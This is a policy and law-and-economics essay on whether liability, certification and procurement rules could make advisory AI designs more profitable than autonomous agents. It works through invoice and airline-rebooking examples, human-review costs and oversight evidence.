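# Can Legal Incentives Steer AI Developers Toward Advisory Rather Than Autonomous Designs?

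## Advisory and autonomous AI, and the laws that could favor one over the other

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can advise a person or act in the person's place. A navigation app and a driverless taxi may compute the same route, but only the taxi drives it. Developers choose between the two designs mostly on commercial grounds, such as what customers will pay for and how often the system goes wrong. The law also affects the choice, because it determines who pays for harm, what a product needs before it can be sold and what public agencies may buy. Some researchers and campaigners want to use those rules to make advisory AI more profitable to build than autonomous AI. Others think the plan would fail, or would make people less safe if it succeeded.

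### Three designs for one job

A company that receives a few hundred invoices a month might buy an AI system to process them. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order, and works out how much the company owes and to whom. The next step depends on the system's design.

An advisory system gives information or recommendations and leaves each consequential act to a person. For example, it might suggest that a clerk pay a supplier $4,200 on Friday, but the money isn't sent until the clerk sends it. A supervised system acts by itself while a person has a duty to watch and take over. It would schedule the same payment and make it on Friday unless the clerk stopped it. An autonomous system, or agent, carries out consequential steps without a person approving each one. It would pay the supplier, and the clerk would learn of the payment afterward from the bank statement.

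Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with altered bank details. With the advisory system, the fraud works only if the clerk approves the invoice. With the supervised system, it works if the clerk does nothing, which is much easier for the fraudster to achieve. With the autonomous system, the software is the only check.

Vendors already describe products at both ends of this range. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* covers software that monitors an inbox for invoices, matches each one to a supplier and writes a draft, which a person must approve before it enters the accounts. American Banker's *How AI agents are infiltrating business payments* reported that Ramp, a business payments company, planned agents that would either approve low-risk expenses or give the human approver a recommendation with reasons, depending on the user's settings. By April 2026, Ramp's *Agentic payments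 explained* (2026) described payments that an agent starts and completes without human approval, within limits the customer sets.

Approval buttons make the distinction between advisory and autonomous designs slightly less clear. If the software prepares a payment and the clerk only clicks "approve", the software mechanically makes the payment. But the design still counts as advisory because nothing happens without the click. Whether the clerk reads the invoice before clicking is a separate and important question.

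### Displaying the answer or carrying it out

The distinction is older than today's AI agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He complained that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent.

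The relevant passage, which also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two kinds of program. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The "tool" then displays that action, its likely consequences and the runners-up, while the "agent" executes it. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look again. Karnofsky thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and have the program display the action instead of executing it. He expected tools to be far safer because people could inspect their reasoning and the tools would have no goal that deceiving people could serve.

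Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, and LessWrong's *Tool AI* records that he answered Karnofsky's essay with further objections. Regulators can write rules for invoice software without settling that dispute. Karnofsky's reply to a different objection is more relevant to the legal question. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He answered that the remedy would then be measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which makes the problem at least as much about human incentives as about computer science.

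### The same model in all three designs

Autonomous and advisory products can usually use the same kind of AI. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, tools such as email or expense software, and the environment, which determines what files and systems the agent can access. In the company's expense example, the harness can include an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation, and a model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it. Similarly, a developer can turn an autonomous invoice system into an advisory one by cutting off its access to the bank, without changing the model.

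Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and user request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent offers search queries and summaries. At the third, the agent makes the plan and does the work, consulting the user on direction. At the fifth, the user only observes. These are sketches of possible products, so they show that developers have the choice but not what it costs them.

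*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulators can build on scales of this kind.

The market for agents fits the argument. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent products. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, yet their autonomy ranged from the lowest of the five levels to the highest. For example, ChatGPT Agent stops for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser carries on once the user has started it.

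A single product can span much of that range. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the settings of Claude Code, a programming agent. In plan mode, the software researches and proposes changes but does not edit the source code. In manual mode, it asks before most edits and commands. In auto mode, it proceeds while a second model checks its actions. The user can switch modes with a keystroke.

Capability still matters, since a model that misreads one invoice in ten should not pay invoices unattended. In the governance framework of *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy it is allowed.

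Users also influence how autonomously an AI system operates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had loosened the controls themselves. A rule that binds the developer therefore governs the defaults and the range of settings directly, but affects how customers use them only indirectly. A seller's contract can partly address this by requiring the customer to have an employee approve every payment, even where the software would run without approval.

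### Liability, certification and procurement

Liability determines who pays after harm has happened. If the invoice system sends $4,200 to a fraudster, the loss could fall on the company that used the software, the developer or an insurer. Under differential liability, a developer would pay more for the same harm if an autonomous system caused it than if an advisory one did. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a version for the most powerful AI. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, proposes shifting responsibility from users to developers as autonomy rises, arguing that control shifts the same way. This would similarly increase developers' liability for more autonomous systems.

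The steepness of the gradient depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and the injured party generally has to prove it. The company would have to show, for instance, that a careful developer would have made the software flag a supplier's sudden change of bank account. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Interface notes that strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and that it can lead people to reconsider an activity as well as take more care over it. Advocates of steering want developers to reconsider autonomous products, not just to build them carefully. A safe harbor frees developers who meet certain conditions from a heavier form of liability. A legislature might impose strict liability for automatic payments, but make developers liable only for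 negligence if their software holds every payment to a new account until a clerk approves it.

Under certification, a regulator or an accredited body approves a product before it is sold, and the developer either cannot sell without the approval or sells more easily with it. Certification favors advisory designs if they need less proof. If software needed a year of testing before it could move money, but none before it could suggest a payment, a developer short of cash would have good reason to release the suggestions first. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would attest to how autonomously an agent behaves. The credentials that developers now advertise mostly do not cover autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that only five of the 30 products documented no compliance standard, but common standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 deal with information security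 and do not grade a product by what it does without a person.

A procurement rule is a condition that a public buyer sets for what it will purchase. It binds only companies that want the contract, but a government can be a large enough customer to make its terms worth meeting. Some agent products have been approved under FedRAMP, a US government program that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. An agency that wanted advisory software might not need a new product, because administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organization. Anthropic already starts sessions in manual mode for customers on its HIPAA configuration, named after the US health privacy law, though users can switch out of it.

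### Why people disagree about steering

The case for advisory designs is that a person decides whether to carry out the AI's recommendation. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. A person who reviews a recommendation has a chance to catch the error and can be held responsible afterward. Karnofsky's hope that people could study a very capable AI's plans before anyone carried them out is a further reason to favor advisory designs.

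Some opponents expect economics to defeat any such rule, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Others doubt that the person adds much safety, and they have some evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and people tired from clicking through prompts are especially prone to it.

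Anthropic sells the product. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may do better at their real jobs. The overlap between the two checks is more informative than the headline rates. Testers refused only six commands that the automatic check let through, so requiring both would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the automatic check alone, and a person added almost nothing on this task. This supports using the automatic check, but a developer could also run that check after a clerk approves each command. The result supports autonomy only if the clerk's time costs more than those rare catches are worth.

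Anthropic has also argued against laws requiring people to approve every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its usage data give this some support. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, even though they approved fewer actions in advance. This is in effect an argument for supervised designs from a company with a commercial interest in them, and most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test the output before relying on it.

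### Profit, design and decision

A rule meant to steer developers toward advice can fail at three points, and each suggests a test.

The profit test is whether the rule changes the relative profit of the two designs. Suppose an autonomous invoice system earns its developer $20 more per customer each month than an advisory one. A rule that adds $10 to the cost of both doesn't change that difference. A rule that adds $5 to the cost of the autonomous system alone narrows the difference to $15, so the developer still builds the autonomous system. The advisory system becomes more profitable only when the extra cost to the autonomous one exceeds $20.

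Even then, the developer may change only the label, which the design test is meant to catch. Companies already use these labels loosely. Microsoft calls its Payables Agent autonomous, although the software posts no invoice without human approval and so counts as advisory here. A law that penalized autonomy would give companies reason to mislabel in the other direction. A developer could rename its agent an assistant, or write into the contract that customers must review each payment, while leaving the software free to pay. What the software can do without human action is better evidence than its name, though it takes some investigation to establish. HubSpot's Breeze agents, among the products Staufer and colleagues examined, ask for approval by default, but those that start on an automatic trigger can run in the background without it.

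The decision test is whether a person then really decides. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence either way, because most commands are harmless. The useful measure is how often people refuse the harmful ones, and whether they have the time, information and authority to do so. How the software presents the choice also seems to matter, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A clerk who approves payments might likewise read one weekly list carefully and pay almost no attention to 200 separate pop-ups.

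## Why buyers and developers prefer systems that act

A legal incentive for advisory designs has to outweigh whatever a buyer gains from a system that acts without a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a well-known account of that gain, Gwern argues that agents finish work sooner because they don't wait for a person, and that the ability to act also makes a system better at learning and reasoning. The argument about speed has held up well. The argument about learning is probably right about how developers should train AI, but it is less relevant to which products they should sell.

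### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, speeding up the program can never make decisions more than twice as fast.

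The same arithmetic applies to invoices. Suppose the software takes five minutes on each invoice, a clerk then takes five minutes to check it, and each waits for the other to finish.

| Software's time per invoice | Invoices per hour with the clerk | Invoices per hour without the clerk | Gain from removing the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| 30 seconds | 10.9 | 120 | 11 times |
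| 3 seconds | 11.9 | 1,200 | 101 times |

The clerk works at the same pace in every row, but the gain from removing the clerk rises from twofold to about a hundredfold. So the pressure toward autonomy grows as the software improves, even if its human reviewers get no worse. Gwern adds that a buyer may accept an AI that is worse than the person in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper.

How much the delay from human oversight matters depends on whether speed is worth money. A trading firm can't fix its delay by hiring a second overseer, because each trade would still wait for someone. A company with invoices due in 30 days loses nothing if a payment goes out five minutes later, and it can double its output by hiring a second clerk, so the bottleneck costs it only wages. Sometimes, though, the people aren't available at any reasonable wage. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it extremely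 difficult to hire and retain enough pilots to oversee its drones.

Gwern also argues that people want results. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. Gwern therefore expects buyers to choose agents unless they are considerably worse, but concedes that legal regulation, along with fear of rare disasters and of failures that hit many systems at once, "may slow or stop" their adoption. Even then, he thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain. This matters for legal steering because a law can pass the profit test without removing that pressure.

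### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern argues that the best agent should never do worse than the best advisory system, because an agent can always choose to only give advice, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In practice, he expects the agent to do better, because choosing actions helps with thinking too. A system can choose which part of a document to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. Similarly, statisticians who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need.

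An advisory product can take most of these actions. Gwern was writing about AI confined to pure computation, a much stricter limit than legal incentives would favor. Software can search ten databases, run its own calculations and discard two drafts before it recommends a payment, and it is still advisory if the clerk sends the money. A developer can also train a model by having it act in simulated offices and then sell it as an adviser, since the same model can serve in both designs.

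The remaining disadvantage of advisory systems is that they learn less from real consequences. An agent that pays invoices learns which suppliers complain. An advisory system can learn this too if the developer collects the clerk's decisions and their results, but it learns nothing about payments the clerk never makes. The disadvantage is probably small where many people follow the advice. Google Maps only gives directions, but enough drivers follow them that, as Gwern points out, it changes the traffic it is trying to predict. He uses the case to show that there is no sharp boundary between advice and action, but it also suggests that an advisory product can have plenty of consequences to learn from.

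### Cheaper software and the same wages

Anthropic stated in its IPO prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Buyers get nearly all of a saving like that from an autonomous product, but much less of it from an advisory one.

Suppose the invoice software costs 50 cents per invoice, and a clerk who costs the company $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each one. The check costs $2.50, so the advisory system costs $3.00 per invoice. If the price of the software falls by 40%, the cost of the autonomous system drops from 50 cents to 30 cents per invoice, but the cost of the advisory system drops only from $3.00 to $2.80, or about 7%. The clerk's time then accounts for 89% of the advisory system's cost.

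The clerk may still be worth the money. If paying a bad invoice loses the company $4,200 and the clerk catches half of the bad invoices, checking pays for itself when more than one invoice in 840 is bad. Each check saves an average of $4.20 if one invoice in 500 is bad, but only 42 cents if one in 5,000 is, and at that lower rate a company that looked only at its own costs would stop checking. This comparison includes only losses that the buyer bears, and liability rules can change who bears them.

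The clerk could also check only payments to new accounts and those above $10,000. If that were one invoice in ten, the average cost of checking would fall to 25 cents per invoice, and the clerk would still see many of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. A rule that requires review of a few risky acts therefore faces much less commercial pressure than one that requires review of everything.

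### What the sales figures show

Companies are buying agents heavily, although vendors' figures rarely separate products that act from products that advise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion across all its products in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Early in 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that sales of its programming agent, Claude Code, were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice the rate at the start of January. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released as a preview that month, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage, according to the prospectus.

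Anthropic's pricing gives it a further reason to prefer agents. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, found that many of its customers pay by usage and that nearly 2,000 pay $1 million or more a year. An agent that works on a task for an hour generally uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question, so it brings in more revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Fried notes that its computing contracts include minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. To meet these commitments, it needs customers who use a lot of computing. A law that pushed it toward short answers and frequent pauses would reduce both its sales and its customers' savings.

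In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app, so that a user can ask a question and then assign a task in the same conversation. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made a similar pitch when it connected its data to ChatGPT in December. Its product marketing chief said that existing permissions and controls would carry over, letting customers move "from having a conversation to actually getting business done". Wheatley (2026) reported the remark in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, along with Salesforce's deals for two companies that automate customer service. Salesforce had completed a $3.6 billion purchase of Fin and agreed to buy Cresta for $2.7 billion.

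Salesforce's own agent sales are harder to interpret. In August, Salesforce reported that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its agent platform, was more than $1.5 billion, up over 240% in a year. But it had just widened the definition to include other AI products, and the total was only about 3% of the revenue it expected for the year. In December it stopped reporting the figure and instead reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). This change doesn't prove that sales fell, because Salesforce increasingly includes agents in licenses that customers already buy, which makes agent revenue hard to isolate. But a task count is poor evidence of what customers would pay for autonomy. The acquisitions are better evidence, at least of what Salesforce expects customers to pay.

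Some buyers also show signs of resistance. Rijo reports that users of Claude's Enterprise plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, so the heavy spending is probably concentrated in programming. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies objecting to their AI bills in June, and quoted a consultant whose client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Price cuts and discounts then reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. However, the companies in the Axios report threatened to switch to cheaper models, and those who switch may keep using agents from a different supplier.

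Usage data are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, meaning that the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half of use in its chat app. But a person may still take the consequential action after handing over a task. For example, a company might have Claude translate an entire contract and then decide for itself whether to sign.

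### Longer tasks, fewer checks

AI systems can now do jobs so long that having a person approve each step makes little sense. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon." A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

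The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

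A model that fails half the time also can't be trusted to pay suppliers unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Horizons at 50% and 80% have followed similar trends, so METR expects the same at higher levels. If so, the jobs that a company can safely leave to an agent are much shorter than 27 hours but are getting longer at about the same rate.

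Approving every step of a long task takes a lot of time, but approving only the finished result can take less. Suppose an agent works overnight on a copy of a company's code, and in the morning an engineer spends an hour deciding whether to adopt the changes. The design is advisory because nothing consequential happens until the engineer accepts, and one hour of review covers work that might have taken a person 27 hours. This works only if the result is much quicker to check than to produce and the agent doesn't need to affect anyone along the way. An agent that negotiates with a supplier can't hold its actions for a final review, because every message it sends affects the supplier.

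### What the reviewer adds

Human review is wasted, even when it costs little, if it makes the outcome worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did beat people working alone, so AI usually helped people, but they often didn't improve on what the AI did alone.

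Across the experiments, people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content, which is a disadvantage for advisory designs because they leave the decision to a person.

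All these experiments predate current models, and better AI should move more tasks into the group where the person is a handicap. Chess went through this change early. In Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among several programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the testers likewise added almost nothing to the automatic check.

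Still, chess programs get a clear result at the end of every game, which most jobs don't provide. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a reviewer's value. A clerk who wrongly delays 20 ordinary invoices but stops one $400,000 fraud has a poor accuracy record, yet saves the employer several years of the clerk's wages.

### Where advice still sells

People add the most value where success is hard to check automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Graders compared the output by hand with what Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main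 findings.

METR's tests of judgment support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and can't easily do the same for tasks where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

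Both tests come from research organizations judging research, which may be harder than most office work. But human review should be worthwhile under the conditions they describe, where the person is better than the model and the model can't be relied on to notice. Epoch found that the models even preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who replaced the human reviewer with a second model might therefore lose much more on a research report than Anthropic loses by using an automatic check for dangerous commands.

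The risk of irreversible acts is another reason to pay for advice. A company can undo a badly filed invoice in a minute, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share of irreversible actions may be low because customers don't give agents those tasks, or just because agents mostly read files and run searches. Either way, a developer could require human approval for irreversible acts while leaving the great majority of steps alone.

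Some buyers are paying for someone to take responsibility. A company that hires an auditor wants an opinion from a person who could lose their license, and a client who asks a lawyer about a merger wants someone to hold accountable if the advice is bad. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models can produce fabricated output, and a professional who passed that output on would still have to answer for it. AI can do much of the analysis for these professionals, and they may need fewer assistants, but replacing them with an agent would remove part of what the client is buying. The law already creates some of this demand, because licensing rules determine who may sign.

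## How liability enters the choice of design

When an airline cancels a flight, it has to rebook the passengers. AI software could book the new flights itself or propose them to an employee, and either design will sometimes strand a passenger by mistake. How much of the passenger's loss the airline and the software's developer have to pay partly determines which design earns them more.

### What a check costs and what it prevents

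A small model shows how this works. Each rebooking is worth v to the airline and costs c to run. The software makes an error in a fraction e of cases, and each error costs the passenger H. Having an employee check the proposal costs h, and a fraction k of the errors survive the check. L_U is the fraction of the harm that the developer and the airline together must pay under the autonomous design (U for unreviewed), and L_A is the same fraction under the advisory design. The surplus that the two companies can share from each rebooking is then:

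- Autonomous: v − c − L_U·e·H
- Advisory: v − c − h − L_A·k·e·H

Advice gives the larger surplus when h is less than e·H·(L_U − k·L_A). The software's price doesn't appear in the formulas because it only determines how the companies divide the surplus. The developer has reason to build whichever design gives the larger surplus, since it can charge more for it.

Suppose a rebooking is worth $10, running the software costs $1, a check costs $4, the software makes an error in 1 of 100 cases, and the check catches half the errors. Suppose also that the companies must pay for all the harm under either design, so L_U and L_A are both 1. If an error costs the passenger $200, perhaps for a hotel and meals, the expected net gain per rebooking is $7 with autonomy and $4 with advice. If an error costs $900 for a last-minute ticket, autonomy nets nothing and advice nets 50 cents. The designs break even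 at $800, where the check prevents $4 of expected harm. Above $1,000, neither design is worth running.

In the economics of accident law, human review counts as a form of care. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. The risk of an accident is 15% without care. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the risk to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. High care prevents the most accidents, but moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces the expected loss by only 2. A company that had to pay for every accident would therefore choose moderate care. Similarly, a developer that pays for all harm will choose human review only where review prevents more harm than it costs.

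Whether human review is worthwhile depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If airline employees caught errors at that rate, a $4 check would be worthwhile only when the expected harm exceeded about $29 per rebooking, and at that level of harm neither design would be worth running.

### When the software improves

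Suppose the developer reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, and an error still costs $900. The check now costs $4 but prevents only 45 cents of expected harm. Equal liability then strongly favors autonomy, and the companies would have to pay about 4.9 times the harm from autonomous errors before liability favored advice again.

| Error rate | Harm per error | Share of harm paid | Autonomous surplus | Advisory surplus |
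|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 | All, both designs | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $900 | All, both designs | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | $900 | Half, both designs | $4.50 | $2.75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 | All, both designs | $8.10 | $4.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 | Five times the harm if autonomous, all if advisory | $4.50 | $4.55 |

The extra liability in the last row is in effect a tax on autonomy. It makes the companies spend $4 to save passengers 45 cents. Supporters of steering could reply that courts undervalue the harm. For instance, an error might erode people's control over important systems, and no passenger can sue over that. This argument is coherent, but at the lower error rate, the check is worth $4 only if an error that courts value at $900 does more than $8,000 of damage.

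Once errors are rare, exempting developers of advisory systems from liability is a weak substitute for charging developers of autonomous ones. Even a full exemption would reduce the amount autonomous developers need to be charged only from 4.9 times the harm to 4.4 times. At the original error rate of one in 100, the same exemption would have reduced it from 94% of the harm to 44%.

Checking only the riskiest cases, as the invoice clerk could, is much more effective. Suppose an employee reviews a tenth of the rebookings and catches 40% of all errors. The cost of checking, averaged over all rebookings, falls to 40 cents each. At the lower error rate, the companies would choose this partial review over full autonomy if they had to pay about 1.04 times the harm from unreviewed errors, barely more than ordinary full liability. The product would still be autonomous for nine rebookings in ten,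 but a law aimed at the riskiest tenth wouldn't need a punitive multiple.

### Strict liability and negligence

The analysis so far has assumed that companies pay for every error, as they would under strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to decide whether a careful company would have included the check. If so, a company that omits the check pays for its errors, while one that includes it owes nothing for the errors that still get through. In the model, this means L_U is 1 and L_A is 0. An ordinary negligence rule can therefore create differential liability without a special statute.

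It can also favor advice too strongly. At the original error rate, the companies save money by checking when an error costs more than $400, but the check prevents more harm than it costs only when an error costs more than $800. At $500, they would pay $4 for a check that prevents $2.50 of harm. At $200, they would skip the check and pay damages. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, derives the general result that companies will meet a standard of care that is somewhat too demanding but ignore one that is far too demanding. If courts charge a careless company only for the errors that a check would have caught, the break-even point returns to $800 and the distortion disappears. But Shavell notes that courts often lack the information to separate those errors from the rest.

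Courts also have trouble judging how well a company carries out a check. It is easy to prove that software had an approval button, but hard to prove that anyone read the screen before clicking. Suppose employees click through in a tenth of the usual time, at a cost of 40 cents, and catch only 5% of errors. If an error costs $900 and the court accepts the button as a sufficient check, the companies earn $8.60 per rebooking from this token check, compared with $5 from a real one. Under strict liability, they would earn 5 cents from the token check and 50 cents from the real one, so the real check would be more profitable even if the court knew nothing about how employees use the software.

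The two rules also affect how many tasks a company automates, which Shavell calls its level of activity. When an error costs $200, a well-informed court wouldn't require a check, so a developer that takes reasonable care in other ways owes nothing under negligence. Competition would push the software's price toward its $1 running cost. Under strict liability the price would be about $3, because it would include $2 of expected harm. At a price of $1, the airline would automate even tasks worth only $2 to it, though each one costs $3 including the harm to passengers. Strict liability would discourage those uses, and autonomy would remain the better design for the rest.

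### Moving the bill from the buyer to the developer

Making the developer pay instead of the airline may not change the design. Suppose the airline must compensate its passengers and each error costs $200. The airline expects to pay $2 in compensation per rebooking, so it will pay the developer at most $8. If the developer must compensate the passengers instead, the airline will pay up to $10, but the developer expects to pay $2 of that in compensation. After the $1 running cost, the developer keeps at most $7 either way. Shavell proves a version of this for products that injure their own buyers. When buyers know the risk of each firm's product, firms take the same care with or without liability, because buyers subtract the expected harm from what they are willing to pay.

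This no longer holds when buyers misjudge the risk. Suppose an error costs $900 and the airline is liable, but it believes errors are a quarter as common as they really are. It would value the autonomous system at $6.75 per rebooking after running costs and the advisory one at about $3.88, so it would wrongly buy the autonomous one. If the developer were liable, the price of the autonomous system would include the full $9 of expected harm per rebooking. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes such a price as an insurance policy bundled with the product. The developer could offer a guarantee voluntarily, but Shavell points out that buyers who underestimate a risk won't want to pay for protection against it.

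Buyers may also know the average risk without being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A developer then can't charge more for better testing, so it has little reason to test better unless it is liable. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, argue that autonomy shifts control from the people who use a system to the companies that produce it, which may justify giving producers more of the responsibility. But developer liability could make AI more autonomous as well as safer, because it encourages developers to reduce errors, and human review becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer.

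Using the courts is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that for each dollar product accident victims receive, legal expenses average more than a dollar. They conclude that liability is often not worth this cost for widely sold products, where regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage safety. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticized that conclusion, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. The dispute probably doesn't extend to new AI agents, because few buyers have much experience of their risks and regulation is still thin. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable for such products.

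Legal costs are one reason to charge companies more than the harm they cause. Shavell argues that a company that causes an accident should pay for the lawsuit as well as the harm, because the accident caused both. On his figures, this could roughly double what the company owes. But the argument applies equally to advisory and autonomous errors, so it doesn't support charging a higher multiple of the harm for autonomous ones.

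### Harm that nobody pays for

Liability can also be much less than the harm, which generally favors autonomy. In the table, paying for half the harm instead of all of it turns a narrow advantage for advice into a clear advantage for autonomy. Liability may fall short because the company is unable to pay or is never sued. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists both among the factors that determine the choice between liability and safety regulation.

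A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million disaster. A human check would cost $300,000 a year and halve the risk. The check is worth having because it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, but the start-up won't pay for it because its own expected loss would fall by only $25,000. Multiplying the damages by five wouldn't change this, since the start-up would still lose at most $5 million. Differential liability is therefore weakest against small developers whose products could do great damage.

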